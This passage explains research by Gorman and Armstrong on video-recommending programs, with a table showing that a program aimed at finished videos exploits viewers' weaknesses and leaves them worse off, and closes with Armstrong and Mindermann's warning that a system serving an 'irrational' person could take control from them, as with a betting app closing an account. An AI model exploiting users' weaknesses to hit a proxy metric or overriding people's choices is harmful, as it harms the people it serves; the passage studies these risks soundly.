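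The assumption is riskier when a company can profit from people's errors. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated two programs, each recommending one video a day out of 1,000. Every video appeals partly to the viewer's preferences, such as her favourite genre, and partly to her weaknesses, such as being unable to resist a cliffhanger. The first program tried to get viewers to finish videos, while the second chose whatever they would like best. Both knew the viewers' preferences, but only the first knew their weaknesses.

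| Aim of the program | Videos watched to the end | Average benefit to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Get her to finish the video | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Choose the video she would like best | About 46% | About +3 |

A benefit of zero means the viewer would have been just as well off doing something else. A company that treated finished videos as proof of what viewers want would judge the first program better. Gorman and Armstrong decided in advance which features counted as weaknesses, so these figures illustrate a danger but don't measure it in any real service.

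Even a program that started with information only about viewers' preferences served them worse over time, because it gradually learned their weaknesses and was still designed to get them to finish videos. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AI systems should learn people's values directly instead of learning their biases and working backwards from behaviour. But somebody would still have to supply the normative assumptions, and Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be too long to write by hand.

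Systems could also make the opposite mistake and treat a preference as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine trying to serve an irrational person's preferences would have a reason to take control away from that person. If a betting app wrongly classed the love of suspense as a bias, it might close the account of a woman who budgets $50 for an evening of betting and enjoys it.
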